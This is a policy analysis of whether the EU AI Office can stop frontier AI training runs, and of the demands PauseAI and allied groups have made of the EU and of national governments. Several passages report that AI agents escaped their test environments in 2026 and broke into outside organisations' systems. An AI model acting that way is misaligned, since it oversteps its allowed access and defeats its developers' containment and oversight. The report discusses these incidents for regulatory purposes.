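# PauseAI and the call for an EU power to stop frontier AI training

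## What the AI Office can and cannot stop

PauseAI is a volunteer-based movement that wants companies to stop developing the most powerful AI systems until someone can show they are safe. Since 2023, it and allied groups in Europe have pressed EU institutions to act, mostly towards an international treaty. They consider the EU's own law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), too weak. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages.

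The EU can keep a finished AI model off the European market, but no article of the AI Act expressly grants the power to forbid or interrupt a training run (a "halting power"). A training run is the continuous computing job in which a company trains a model. Lawyers disagree about whether some of the Act's vaguer wording comes close to granting a halting power.

### The Office, the models and the threshold

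The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and developers can build them into many products. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, every reference to the Office means the Commission, so the two names are nearly interchangeable below.

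The Act's strictest model rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold measures computation rather than danger, and a model can cross it partway through training, before anyone has tested the finished model. According to the law firm BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has "high impact capabilities", or of being able to foresee that it might. Companies with systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce the dangers of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among these dangers.

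The rules apply regardless of where a company is located. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act, they bind any "provider" that places a model on the EU market. A provider is someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and that second condition causes most of the problems discussed below.

### From questions to fines

Under Article 91, the Commission may request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Before the formal request, the Office can hold talks, called a "structured dialogue". The request must give a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers.

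Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model directly when the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside evaluators and demand access, including to source code. The European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, allow evaluators to get the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off its logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators try.

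Then comes Article 93, the closest thing in the Act to a stop button. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to do any of the following:

- comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which concern matters such as documentation
- "implement mitigation measures", if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"
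- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

A company can also offer commitments of its own during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make these binding and close the matter.

All of these are requests, which the Commission can back with fines under Article 101. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The maximum is the same for breaking the Act's rules, withholding information, refusing access and ignoring a requested measure. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for failures over information and access, but the current text of Article 101 does not include one. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

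Under the procedural rules, the Commission may also *order* interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, and the measures can include preventing a model from reaching the market.

Companies' duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. In between, the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks amended passages, and it marks none in Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101. But the package also made the Office responsible for enforcing rules on AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and on AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

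### A US company with an unreleased model

A Californian company that plans to train a model using 3 × 10^25 operations and sell it worldwide would not need an EU licence to begin. It should notify the Commission, because it can foresee crossing the threshold. On the Commission's reading of the Act, the company's duty to manage risk starts when the large training run does. The Office can ask the company questions, but Articles 91 to 93 do not mention stopping the run.

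After the training run ends, only our company's employees use the model for some months. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Whether the Act covers a model at this stage depends on some awkward drafting. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that it sells or "puts into service", and the exception for purely internal processes does not apply to systemic-risk models. This seems to cover our company's model, except that the Act's definition of putting a system into service, which Pistillo examines closely, refers to supply for "own use in the Union". Engineers using the model in San Francisco are not using it in the Union, though colleagues in a Dublin office might be.

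Once the company offers the model in the EU, the doubts fall away and every power applies.

| Stage | What the Office can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Receive the company's notification | No approval or licence to refuse |
| During the run | Ask for information, if the Commission's reading of the Act holds | No express power to stop the run; research exemption disputed |
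| Internal use | Possibly request information, access and mitigation | Unclear whether the Act covers the model, above all if staff use it only outside the EU |
| At release in the EU | Evaluate the model; request a restriction; in urgent cases order the company to keep it off the market | Applies to the EU market only |
| After release | All of the above, plus withdrawal, recall and fines | The company can go on training and selling elsewhere |

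The company can also avoid the Office's control at the fourth step by leaving Europe out of the release. The Office would then have leverage only through any other products the company sells in the EU.

### Could a "mitigation measure" be a halt to training?

Article 93 does not list what counts as a mitigation measure. Recital 164, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions risk mitigation alongside restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model, which suggests that the drafters meant something other than removal from the market. Suspending a dangerous training run would fit the ordinary meaning of "mitigation measure".

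The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply, offers better support. Its Measure 4.2, which Pistillo quotes, commits signatories to "only proceed with the development" of a model if they have determined its systemic risks to be acceptable. Signatories have therefore accepted in writing that not proceeding is sometimes the right response to risk, and it would be odd if the Commission could never ask for it. Most leading Western labs signed, but Meta did not (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026).

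The structure of Article 93 suggests the opposite. The Commission can request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, and a training run in its first week has produced very little to evaluate. By the third month there is more to test, since developers usually save intermediate versions. The drafters also listed the most severe measures they wanted, and all of them concern the market. Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act for the European Parliament, similarly told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Office can demand mitigation and, as a last resort, limit or recall a dangerous model that is on the EU market. The legal paper *The Law of Stop* (2026) also identifies restriction, withdrawal and recall as the Commission's power over general-purpose models. The Act requires certain high-risk AI systems to have a stop function,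 but the paper finds that no public authority gets the power to use it.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which mitigation measures they could require. His example was cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed a safety problem. He treats even this measure, which is far milder than suspending a training run, as something still to clarify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, do not resolve the question because they explain which companies and models the duties cover.

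On balance, the wording could support a request to suspend one training run, late in the run and after a worrying evaluation, at a company that does business in the EU. It could not support a general pause, because Article 93 applies to one provider at a time and requires evidence about a specific model. If the company refused, the Commission could fine it or close off the EU market, but it could not shut down a data centre outside the EU, such as one in Texas.

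### Does the research exemption cover unreleased models?

This question comes before the last one, because the meaning of "mitigation" hardly matters if the Act does not apply to a model in training.

The companies can draw on several provisions of the Act. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" from the Act until a model reaches the market or goes into service. Recital 25 extends this exemption to product-oriented work, so commercially motivated development can still qualify. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

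By contrast, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which the law firm Bird & Bird quotes in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, start a model's "lifecycle" at the large pre-training run. This is the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of data. In September 2026 the Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The guidelines do not bind the EU's courts, though, and a court would have to reconcile them with Article 2(8).

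One way to do that is by timing. The exemption protects the work until release. A company that releases a model in the EU must have managed its risks from the first day of training, and if it did not, the Commission can fine it afterwards. The procedural rules give the Commission five years from the conduct to do so. This reading gives effect to both texts, but it would leave the Office without authority to stop a reckless training run, even though it could punish the company later.

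Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the exemption for development plausibly ends earlier, when a company starts using a model internally. After that, he argues, only a model used solely for scientific research stays outside the Act. A lab whose legal department also used the model would lose the exemption. This would bring much hidden activity under supervision. But on Pistillo's reading, research and development before internal use is still arguably outside the Act, and he calls the whole issue an open question. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares much the same about the Office's powers over models in testing. He sees the Act as "product legislation", built around the moment a product enters the market.

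Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. In the summer of 2026, several companies ran tests that they meant to keep contained, but their AI agents (models that act on computers by themselves) escaped and entered other organisations' systems. It is unclear whether the escapes turned these into real-world tests. The companies will presumably say they did not, since they never planned them as such.

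### Enforcement so far

The Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts its evaluation unit at 36 staff. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, reports that the Office was adding 38 people. The two figures may describe the same team. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

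The Office's stated policy is also to rely on technical dialogues with companies and to use formal powers where those fail, as Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) summarises it. Before August, it had little choice but to rely on dialogue. According to The Next Web, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it.

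The escaped agents are the first serious test of the AI Office. An OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Google disclosed a similar incident in September. When asked that month about calls to slow AI development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, although the Commission's president had just proposed talks with the labs on the pace of development.

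The Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 providers. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Euronews first reported this in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

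On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published two days later. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission argues this, it will be directly challenging the research exemption, and the outcome will matter for many cases besides these two.

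Under the procedural rules, formal proceedings would still lead towards a possible fine, not a halt. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the company can keep training in the meantime.

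## What PauseAI has asked of the EU since 2023

PauseAI first protested in Brussels on 23 May 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft and the AI Office did not exist. *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023), an article in Politico, reported that five people stood outside Microsoft's office, one with a placard about a 10% risk of extinction. The group was a month old and had about 140 members on its chat server. Its Dutch founder, Joep Meindertsma, had put his job as head of a software firm on hold to run it.

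The activists chose Microsoft because it was hosting an AI event that day and had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but their demand was addressed to public authorities. PauseAI (2023) wanted "our governments (and the EU, specifically)" to organise a summit on the risks of AI, and to pause AI development "until we are sufficiently prepared". It argued that governments would have to impose the pause because companies would not give up their competitive position voluntarily. It wanted a summit because no country was willing to pause first, so governments would have to agree on the pause together.

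Volpicelli describes the demands slightly differently, as a stop to the "roll-out" of ever more powerful systems and a treaty for all governments to sign. The difference matters legally because the Commission can now request a stop to roll-out, which is a market restriction, but would need a separate power to halt development. PauseAI's own text, which refers to development, is the better guide to what the group wanted.

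Meindertsma had also arranged to meet an official from a Commission cabinet (a commissioner's private office) that day, but the meeting was postponed. The idea of a summit already had some support in the European Parliament, where members (MEPs) working on the AI Act had called for an international conference on AI a month earlier. The British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but it did not lead to a pause.

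### Inside the Parliament, February 2026

PauseAI held a training weekend for its volunteers, PauseCon Brussels, from 21 to 23 February 2026. On the Monday, it filled a room in the European Parliament for a conference, then held a demonstration in the square outside. The organisers had first planned the weekend for the run-up to Christmas. According to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, changing the dates allowed them to secure Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, for a panel with European lawmakers.

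Ondřej Kolář, a Czech MEP, co-hosted the conference. Eight of the 720 MEPs came, by the organisers' count. Russell told them that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control". Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, asked them to support a pause in the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability at virtually all intellectual tasks.

PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* quotes four of the MEPs:

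- Kolář warned that "if we don't regulate the pace of development something terrible might happen".
- Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, wanted to work with the companies' chief executives on a framework, and said that "political momentum is gathering towards a moratorium on AI development".
- Brando Benifei, the AI Act negotiator, called loss of control a real threat and said, "We need to deal with the risk."
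- Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament, said that AI needs a global approach but that "we can still influence governance structures".

The title of PauseAI's account is fair, since these MEPs did acknowledge the risks, but they did not go much further. Only Bricmont mentioned a moratorium, and she described it as gathering support without saying that she would propose one. Kolář talked about pacing, which is a different and milder policy. None of the four promised a bill, an amendment or a resolution, even in the remarks PauseAI chose to quote.

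Benifei seems to have been more specific in the discussion. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review of the British chapter's work, he argued that the AI Act is more than a product regulation and that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice could be extended to cover models that companies use only internally. PauseAI's leaders later gave a stronger account of his remarks, saying he suggested extending the Code towards conditional restrictions on *development* once a model passes certain capability thresholds.

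The proposal to cover internal use would close a gap in supervision, whereas the proposal to restrict development would set a point at which companies must stop building. This stronger proposal could build on Measure 4.2 of the Code, which leaves signatories to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. A capability threshold would leave less of that judgement to them. Of the ideas the organisers report from the conference, this one comes closest to a European halt on training, and it would not need a treaty. But a company could avoid the restriction by not signing the Code.

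The organisers also say that an MEP at the conference agreed with them but told them she could not act without public support. They name Bricmont as the MEP who asked for more public support. They conclude that lawmakers have heard enough arguments and now need voters who care. This may be right, but the evidence is one conversation, and the MEP may have just been ending it politely. The conclusion also suits an organisation that exists to mobilise voters.

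### The three demands outside

At half past three that afternoon, about 100 people gathered on the Place du Luxembourg, in front of the Parliament, around a large black box that represented the opacity of AI systems. Attendance had grown from five people in 2023, but many of the demonstrators were probably among the roughly 80 activists from 15 countries who had come to Brussels for the training weekend.

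PauseAI's call to the demonstration asked the EU to "lead the way" by doing three things:

1. Open talks on a worldwide treaty under which companies would pause work on AI "beyond the current state of the art". The pause would depend on "demonstrable progress" in safety and alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.
2. Establish international oversight "before further scaling proceeds". This would include monitoring of computing power, mandatory safety evaluations and "enforceable red lines".
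3. Champion democratic governance of AI, so that a handful of corporations and governments do not make decisions that affect everyone.

Together, the treaty and oversight demands set two conditions for ending a pause. Researchers would have to show progress on safety, and an international oversight system would have to be running. Either condition could be met years before the other. The call does not define how much progress is enough or specify who would enforce the red lines. The demand for democratic governance is the vaguest because it specifies no institution or procedure.

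The EU's role here is diplomatic. It could do everything on the list without amending the AI Act, but it would still have no power to stop a training run in Europe unless the treaty gave it one.

### A useful law for a different problem

PauseAI's criticism of the AI Act is fairly mild. At the conference, Fournes called it important legislation but said that it "was not designed to address the existential risk" arising from the race to build superintelligence. The call to the demonstration likewise said that the EU "has already shown leadership with the AI Act" and must now go further.

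The dangers that companies must assess under the Act include loss of control, so Fournes would be wrong if he meant that the Act overlooks catastrophic risk. His point about the race is much stronger. The Act makes each company responsible only for its own model. Suppose five companies all carry out their risk assessments properly, and each then trains a more dangerous model because the other four are about to. None of them has necessarily broken the Act, and no article allows the AI Office to tell all five to wait.

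PauseAI proposes an International AI Safety Agency that would oversee a global pause and decide when companies could safely develop more powerful systems, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Under the plan, any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system, which would give countries without a leading AI company bargaining power. The British chapter leaves the detailed drafting of treaties to other organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California.

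This design places the power to halt training above the EU level. Neither the 2023 call nor the 2026 one mentions the AI Office, and no known PauseAI text names it as the body that should hold such a power. PauseAI may have asked for more in its responses to the Commission's consultations.

### The petition of August 2026

The demand closest to an EU power to stop frontier training is in *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition that PauseAI supported as a partner. WeMove Europe, a campaigning organisation that claims a community of more than 700,000 people, launched it in August 2026, after AI agents from several companies had broken into outside systems. The petition is addressed to the European Commission, the European Parliament and the member states.

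It makes six demands. One asks for transparency and legal liability, another for human control over important decisions, and a third for AI that serves the common good over investors' profits. A fourth asks the EU to lead international efforts towards a global oversight committee, which would work on a temporary pause "until a global treaty is drafted". These four demands could have come from earlier campaigns.

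The remaining two requests are new. PauseAI asks the EU to make companies prove that their most powerful systems are "safe-by-design before they can build or release them", and to "stop the development of AI systems that show dangerous capabilities" until someone can guarantee their safety.

The petition's words "build" and "stop the development" call for powers that the AI Office does not expressly have. In the earlier example, a Californian company plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations. Under the AI Act, it notifies the Commission and starts. Under the petition, it would first have to prove that the model will be safe, which amounts to needing a licence to train. If it got the licence, and a version saved in the third month turned out to be very good at breaking into computer networks, the EU would have to stop the run. The petition asks European institutions to require the proof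 and stop the run themselves, without waiting for a treaty, whereas PauseAI's demonstrators in February had asked them to negotiate.

The petition is less clear about who would give the order. Under its opening paragraph, companies would prove to "independent evaluators" that their systems are safe, but the petition does not specify who would appoint the evaluators or whether a company would have to obey their verdict. Of the three addressees, the Commission proposes and enforces EU laws, while the Parliament and the member states' ministers adopt them. Creating a halting power would take all three, through a new law or an amendment to the AI Act. The petition mentions neither the Act nor the AI Office.

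The test is even less clear. The petitioners set no threshold for "most powerful", though they could have used the Act's 10^25 operations. "Dangerous capabilities" could cover a great deal, because a model that finds security flaws for criminals also finds them for the people who repair software. It is also unclear what proof a company could offer for a model it has not yet trained. It might present the design, results from smaller models and its security arrangements, much as the builder of a nuclear plant has to make a safety case before construction. But if "prove" is meant literally, then on PauseAI's own view nobody can do it yet. *One year of PauseAI UK* refers to the period "before safe AI is technically feasible". On that reading, the demand would amount to a ban on building any of the most powerful models for as long as that period lasts.

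The text gives three different conditions for ending the pause. In the opening paragraph, the pause ends when companies have proved to independent evaluators that their systems are safe. In the demand about dangerous capabilities, it ends when someone can guarantee safety. In the demand about international efforts, it ends when a global treaty has been drafted. This last condition is surprisingly weak, because the pause would end even if no country ever signed the treaty.

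The translations add to the uncertainty. WeMove Europe's *L’IA doit être à notre service, pas à celui des milliardaires* (2026) and WeMove Europe's *KI sollte uns dienen, nicht den Tech-Milliardären!* (2026) put some of the main points differently:

| | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must prove safety before | building or releasing a system | developing or marketing it | developing or using it |
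| If a system looks dangerous, the EU should | stop its development | slow or curb it (*freiner*) | stop its development |
| In international efforts, the EU should | lead | lead | support and strengthen |

Read literally, the German version would cover a model that only the company's own engineers use, which is the stage where the AI Act is most uncertain. Under the French version, it would be enough for the EU to slow down a dangerous project. These differences are probably accidents of translation, since the French text still ends by calling for a pause. But a Commission official looking for the mildest version of the petition could cite the French one.

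Two of the petition's supporting claims are exaggerated. It says that "nobody is checking their work before these systems go out into the world". Companies already had to assess the risks of their systemic-risk models, and the Commission had just gained the power to evaluate them, though no authority has to approve a model before its release. The petition also says that the people who build AI "are asking for a break". In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies sent the US government an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for help in developing tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down, but did not ask for a pause.

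In September the head of Anthropic called for slower development and more time for testing, and European governments responded. Germany, one of the petition's addressees, rejected a pause on the grounds that it would mean falling behind, according to *L'Europe entre dans le débat sur la sécurité de l'IA* (Heine, 2026).

### London, Paris and Berlin

PauseAI's largest European protests have taken place outside the EU, in London. Joseph Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that he was one of only two people at the first London protest, held outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023. On 28 February 2026, five days after the Brussels demonstration, more than 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to PauseAI (2026), they wanted the companies' chief executives to publicly support a pause. PauseAI marched with Pull the Plug, a group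 that campaigns against the harms AI already causes, and the two groups turned out in equal numbers.

In September Miller, now director of PauseAI UK, and other campaigners protested at Downing Street. They wanted the British government to stop companies from developing the next generation of AI. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in the preceding days, after news of the hacking agents and researchers' warnings about extinction.

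On 21 November the campaigners marched from the BBC to Downing Street to demand a pause and international regulation. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported hundreds of marchers, and CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported nearly a thousand. Earlier in the year, PauseAI UK had estimated that attendance at its protests was doubling roughly every seven months. That trend would take attendance from 300 in February to a little over 700 by late November, which fits either report. The growth is quick, though a march of a thousand people is still small for London.

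Pause IA, the French chapter, called a march in Paris for 14 November in support of an international treaty. The planned route went from the US embassy to the Chinese embassy (Boero (2026), *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*). The organisers timed their appeal for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in China a few days later. They asked the two presidents to agree to end the AI arms race, and asked nothing of the EU (appeal reproduced in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*).

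About 90 people rallied at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin on 1 November. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) records their demand that Germany start negotiations for an international AI agreement, together with the other EU member states and partners such as Britain.

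## How German activists argue for a power to halt

PauseAI Germany, the movement's German chapter, wants an international agency to decide whether companies may train the most powerful AI models. It made this demand in the lobby register of the Bundestag, the German parliament, where groups that seek to influence lawmakers disclose their aims and funding. The few lines in Lobbyregister's *PauseAI Germany* (2026) describe a power to halt training more exactly than the Brussels demonstrators or the WeMove Europe petitioners did.

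The group calls for a ban on developing superintelligence under international law. States could lift the ban only when there was a broad scientific consensus that development would be safe, and strong public approval. It also wants:

- an international AI safety agency to approve training runs and assess safety, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites
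- technical thresholds that determine which systems need approval
- independent safety tests before release
- international verification.

The group first filed this wording on 28 January 2026, in Lobbyregister's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), and has not changed it since, so it predates the summer's incidents with escaped AI agents. The two conditions for lifting the ban come almost word for word from the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter with more than 130,000 signatures. The group quotes the letter on its home page, PauseAI's *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern*, where it also suggests a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as a possible solution.

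### How a training licence would work

The register entry gives the parts of a licensing system but not the order in which they operate. The most natural reading is this:

1. States sign a treaty that bans superintelligence and creates the agency.
2. The treaty or the agency sets a threshold. It could use computing operations, as the AI Act does, because a company can estimate these before it starts.
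3. A company that plans a training run above the threshold applies for approval. The agency assesses the plan and approves or refuses it.
4. Inspectors check that nobody is training above the threshold without approval.
5. Independent evaluators test the finished model before the company releases it.

If the threshold were 10^25 operations, the Californian company from the earlier example would have to wait for an answer before starting the training run, and could not start it if refused.

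This would let the agency forbid a training run, but the group does not mention a power to interrupt one. If an approved model showed dangerous capabilities partway through training, the agency would need a right to withdraw its approval. Licensing authorities in other fields often have this right, and treaty drafters could easily add it.

The relation between the ban and the licence is a bigger problem. Nobody can be sure before a training run whether it will produce superintelligence, so the agency would have to guess. A cautious agency might refuse every run that went beyond today's models, which would amount to a pause in frontier training. A less cautious one might approve several more generations and refuse only a run that seemed likely to produce superintelligence. The group's text allows both approaches, and most of the disagreement over a pause is about the difference between them.

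The parent movement, PauseAI (2024), was more specific and proposed a pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, a threshold that companies passed long ago. It also argued that individual countries, above all the United States, "can and should" pause now, before there is a worldwide agreement. The German group's register entry includes only the call for a worldwide pause.

### What is left for Germany and the EU

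According to the register entry, Germany should argue for the agreement in the EU and at the United Nations. PauseAI Deutschland's press release for its November rally, *PauseAI fordert am Brandenburger Tor ein internationales KI-Abkommen* (2026), likewise leaves the treaty talks to national governments and gives the European Commission no particular role.

Neither the AI Act nor the AI Office appears in the register entry, the press release or the group's home page as it stood in March 2026. These are short campaign texts, so the omission does not prove that the group has no view on the Act. The group told the register that it contacts members of the European Parliament and takes part in EU consultations, where the Act would be hard to avoid. But its public case for a power to halt training does not depend on EU law.

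PauseAI Germany compares the agency it wants to the IAEA, but it is asking for considerably more power than the IAEA has. National regulators, not the IAEA, license nuclear power stations. The IAEA's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. If a country breaks its obligations, the IAEA can report it to the UN Security Council, but it cannot shut down a reactor. The comparison could therefore have led the group to the AI Office.

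A closer copy of the nuclear system would have national or European authorities license training runs and the international agency inspect the results. In the EU, the AI Office would be an obvious candidate to issue the licences, though it would need a new legal power to refuse a training run. Nuclear oversight offers a precedent for this division of labour, since the Commission has its own nuclear inspectors, who work alongside those of the IAEA. The group has not made this argument in the texts above, and it would have to if it wanted an EU halting power rather than a global one.

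### A small group with no budget

PauseAI Germany had 101 members in January 2026, all of them individuals. It reported to the register that in 2025 it spent nothing on lobbying, employed nobody to do it, and received no donations or membership fees. Seven people represent it to politicians. The financial figures cover the year before it registered, so they may understate its current resources.

By November the group had 15 local branches and had been in contact with more than 100 Bundestag offices since January. The Bundestag has 630 members, so that is about one office in six, which is a lot for volunteers. However, "contact" can mean anything from a long meeting to an exchange of emails, and the group does not claim that any of these offices has endorsed a pause.

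Its presence on the streets is much smaller. The first of three recent rallies in Berlin may not have been PauseAI's, since the invitation, *AI-Safety Protest Berlin*, lists Henrik Jacobsen as host and mentions no organisation. The rally took place around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The meeting point was Invalidenstraße 44, then the address of the federal ministry for digital affairs and transport. Jacobsen complained that the summit's agenda left very little time for safety, and called on all nations to create treaties and regulations against "serious and existential risks". He did not ask for a pause or mention the EU.

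PauseAI did organise the second rally, in mid-September 2026, days after the heads of large AI companies had warned about superintelligence. Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026) calls it one of the first of its kind in Germany. The newspaper describes the demand as slowing AI development rather than pausing it, though that may be the reporter's wording. It gives no turnout figure with its photograph of the rally, but the headline is about how few people take to the streets over their worries about AI.

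The third was the November rally at the Brandenburg Gate, a day before the federal government's digital summit. About 90 people demonstrated, less than a third of the crowd in London in February. This time they demanded an international agreement to pause developing the most powerful AI systems until someone could guarantee safety and democratic control.

This demand would have more immediate effects than the one in the lobby register. Under a ban on superintelligence, companies could still train stronger models below that level if the agency approved. A pause on "the most powerful" systems would stop frontier training as soon as the agreement took effect. The conditions for lifting the restrictions also differ. In the register, they are scientific consensus and public approval, while the rally's organisers required safety and democratic control. A government would need to know which demand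 the group meant before negotiating on its behalf.

### Brooms, reactors and professors

Benjamin Schmidt, one of the group's two leaders, gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. He told the Walsroder Zeitung that as a computer science student ten or twelve years ago, he had thought superintelligence was at least 50 years away and had assumed nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they could not control. ChatGPT and then AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, changed his mind about the timing.

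Schmidt explains his worry through Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which many Germans learn at school. An apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, then finds he has forgotten the spell to stop it. He splits the broom with an axe, and two brooms carry on fetching water. The poem suits the case for a training licence better than the case for an emergency stop, because the apprentice's mistake is to start before he knows how to stop, and his attempt to interrupt the broom makes things worse. Schmidt's point is that AI has no master like the one who comes home at the end of the poem and puts everything right.

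The poem illustrates the danger but gives no reason to think AI will behave like the broom. At the Brandenburg Gate, Karl-Ludwig von Wendt, who took a doctorate on AI in 1988 and writes thrillers about it as Karl Olsberg, instead blamed human stupidity, such as racing to be the first to build an AI that the winner can no longer control. This is a better argument for a treaty, because one careful company or country cannot end a race by stopping alone.

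Schmidt told the same rally that "we are not against technology" but for a future in which humanity is still in control. The group adds that it does not want to abolish today's AI. This is consistent with the licensing plan, under which companies could go on selling existing models and training small ones. It does not address the German government's economic objection, however, which is about falling behind. To meet that objection, the group has to argue that the agreement would bind Germany's competitors as well.

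The nuclear comparison supports that answer because rival powers have accepted inspections of a dangerous technology before. *Der Atomsperrvertrag als Vorbild für KI-Regeln* (Erbe, 2026) reports that experts consider the controls under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty an imperfect model for AI, but a start. The comparison is also useful to PauseAI Germany because a German minister has used it.

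The group's best evidence of outside support is that 153 professors signed an appeal for an AI safety agreement before the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. They include Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. His name will attract attention in Germany, but he is not a specialist in AI safety. Signing the appeal also does not necessarily mean supporting a ban or a pause, because a safety agreement could consist of testing and reporting rules.

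Other academics preferred milder measures. In September, the Science Media Center Germany, which gathers expert comment for journalists, asked nine researchers about the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. According to the center's summary, Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, favour regulation and evaluation and think the risks are real but hard to measure. If the risks are hard to measure, an agency will also find it hard to decide which training runs to refuse.

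### The leaders' own words

In its November press release, PauseAI Germany cites Chancellor Friedrich Merz, Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger and President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, and asks the government to follow their words with action. This tactic is effective for a group of this size because an official who dismisses the activists' worries also has to dismiss the chancellor's. The citations are broadly fair, but none of the statements amounts to support for a pause.

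Merz was one of 22 leaders who signed a declaration in September, along with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) warns that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (Reich, 2026) reports that some critics dismissed the plan as a sham solution.

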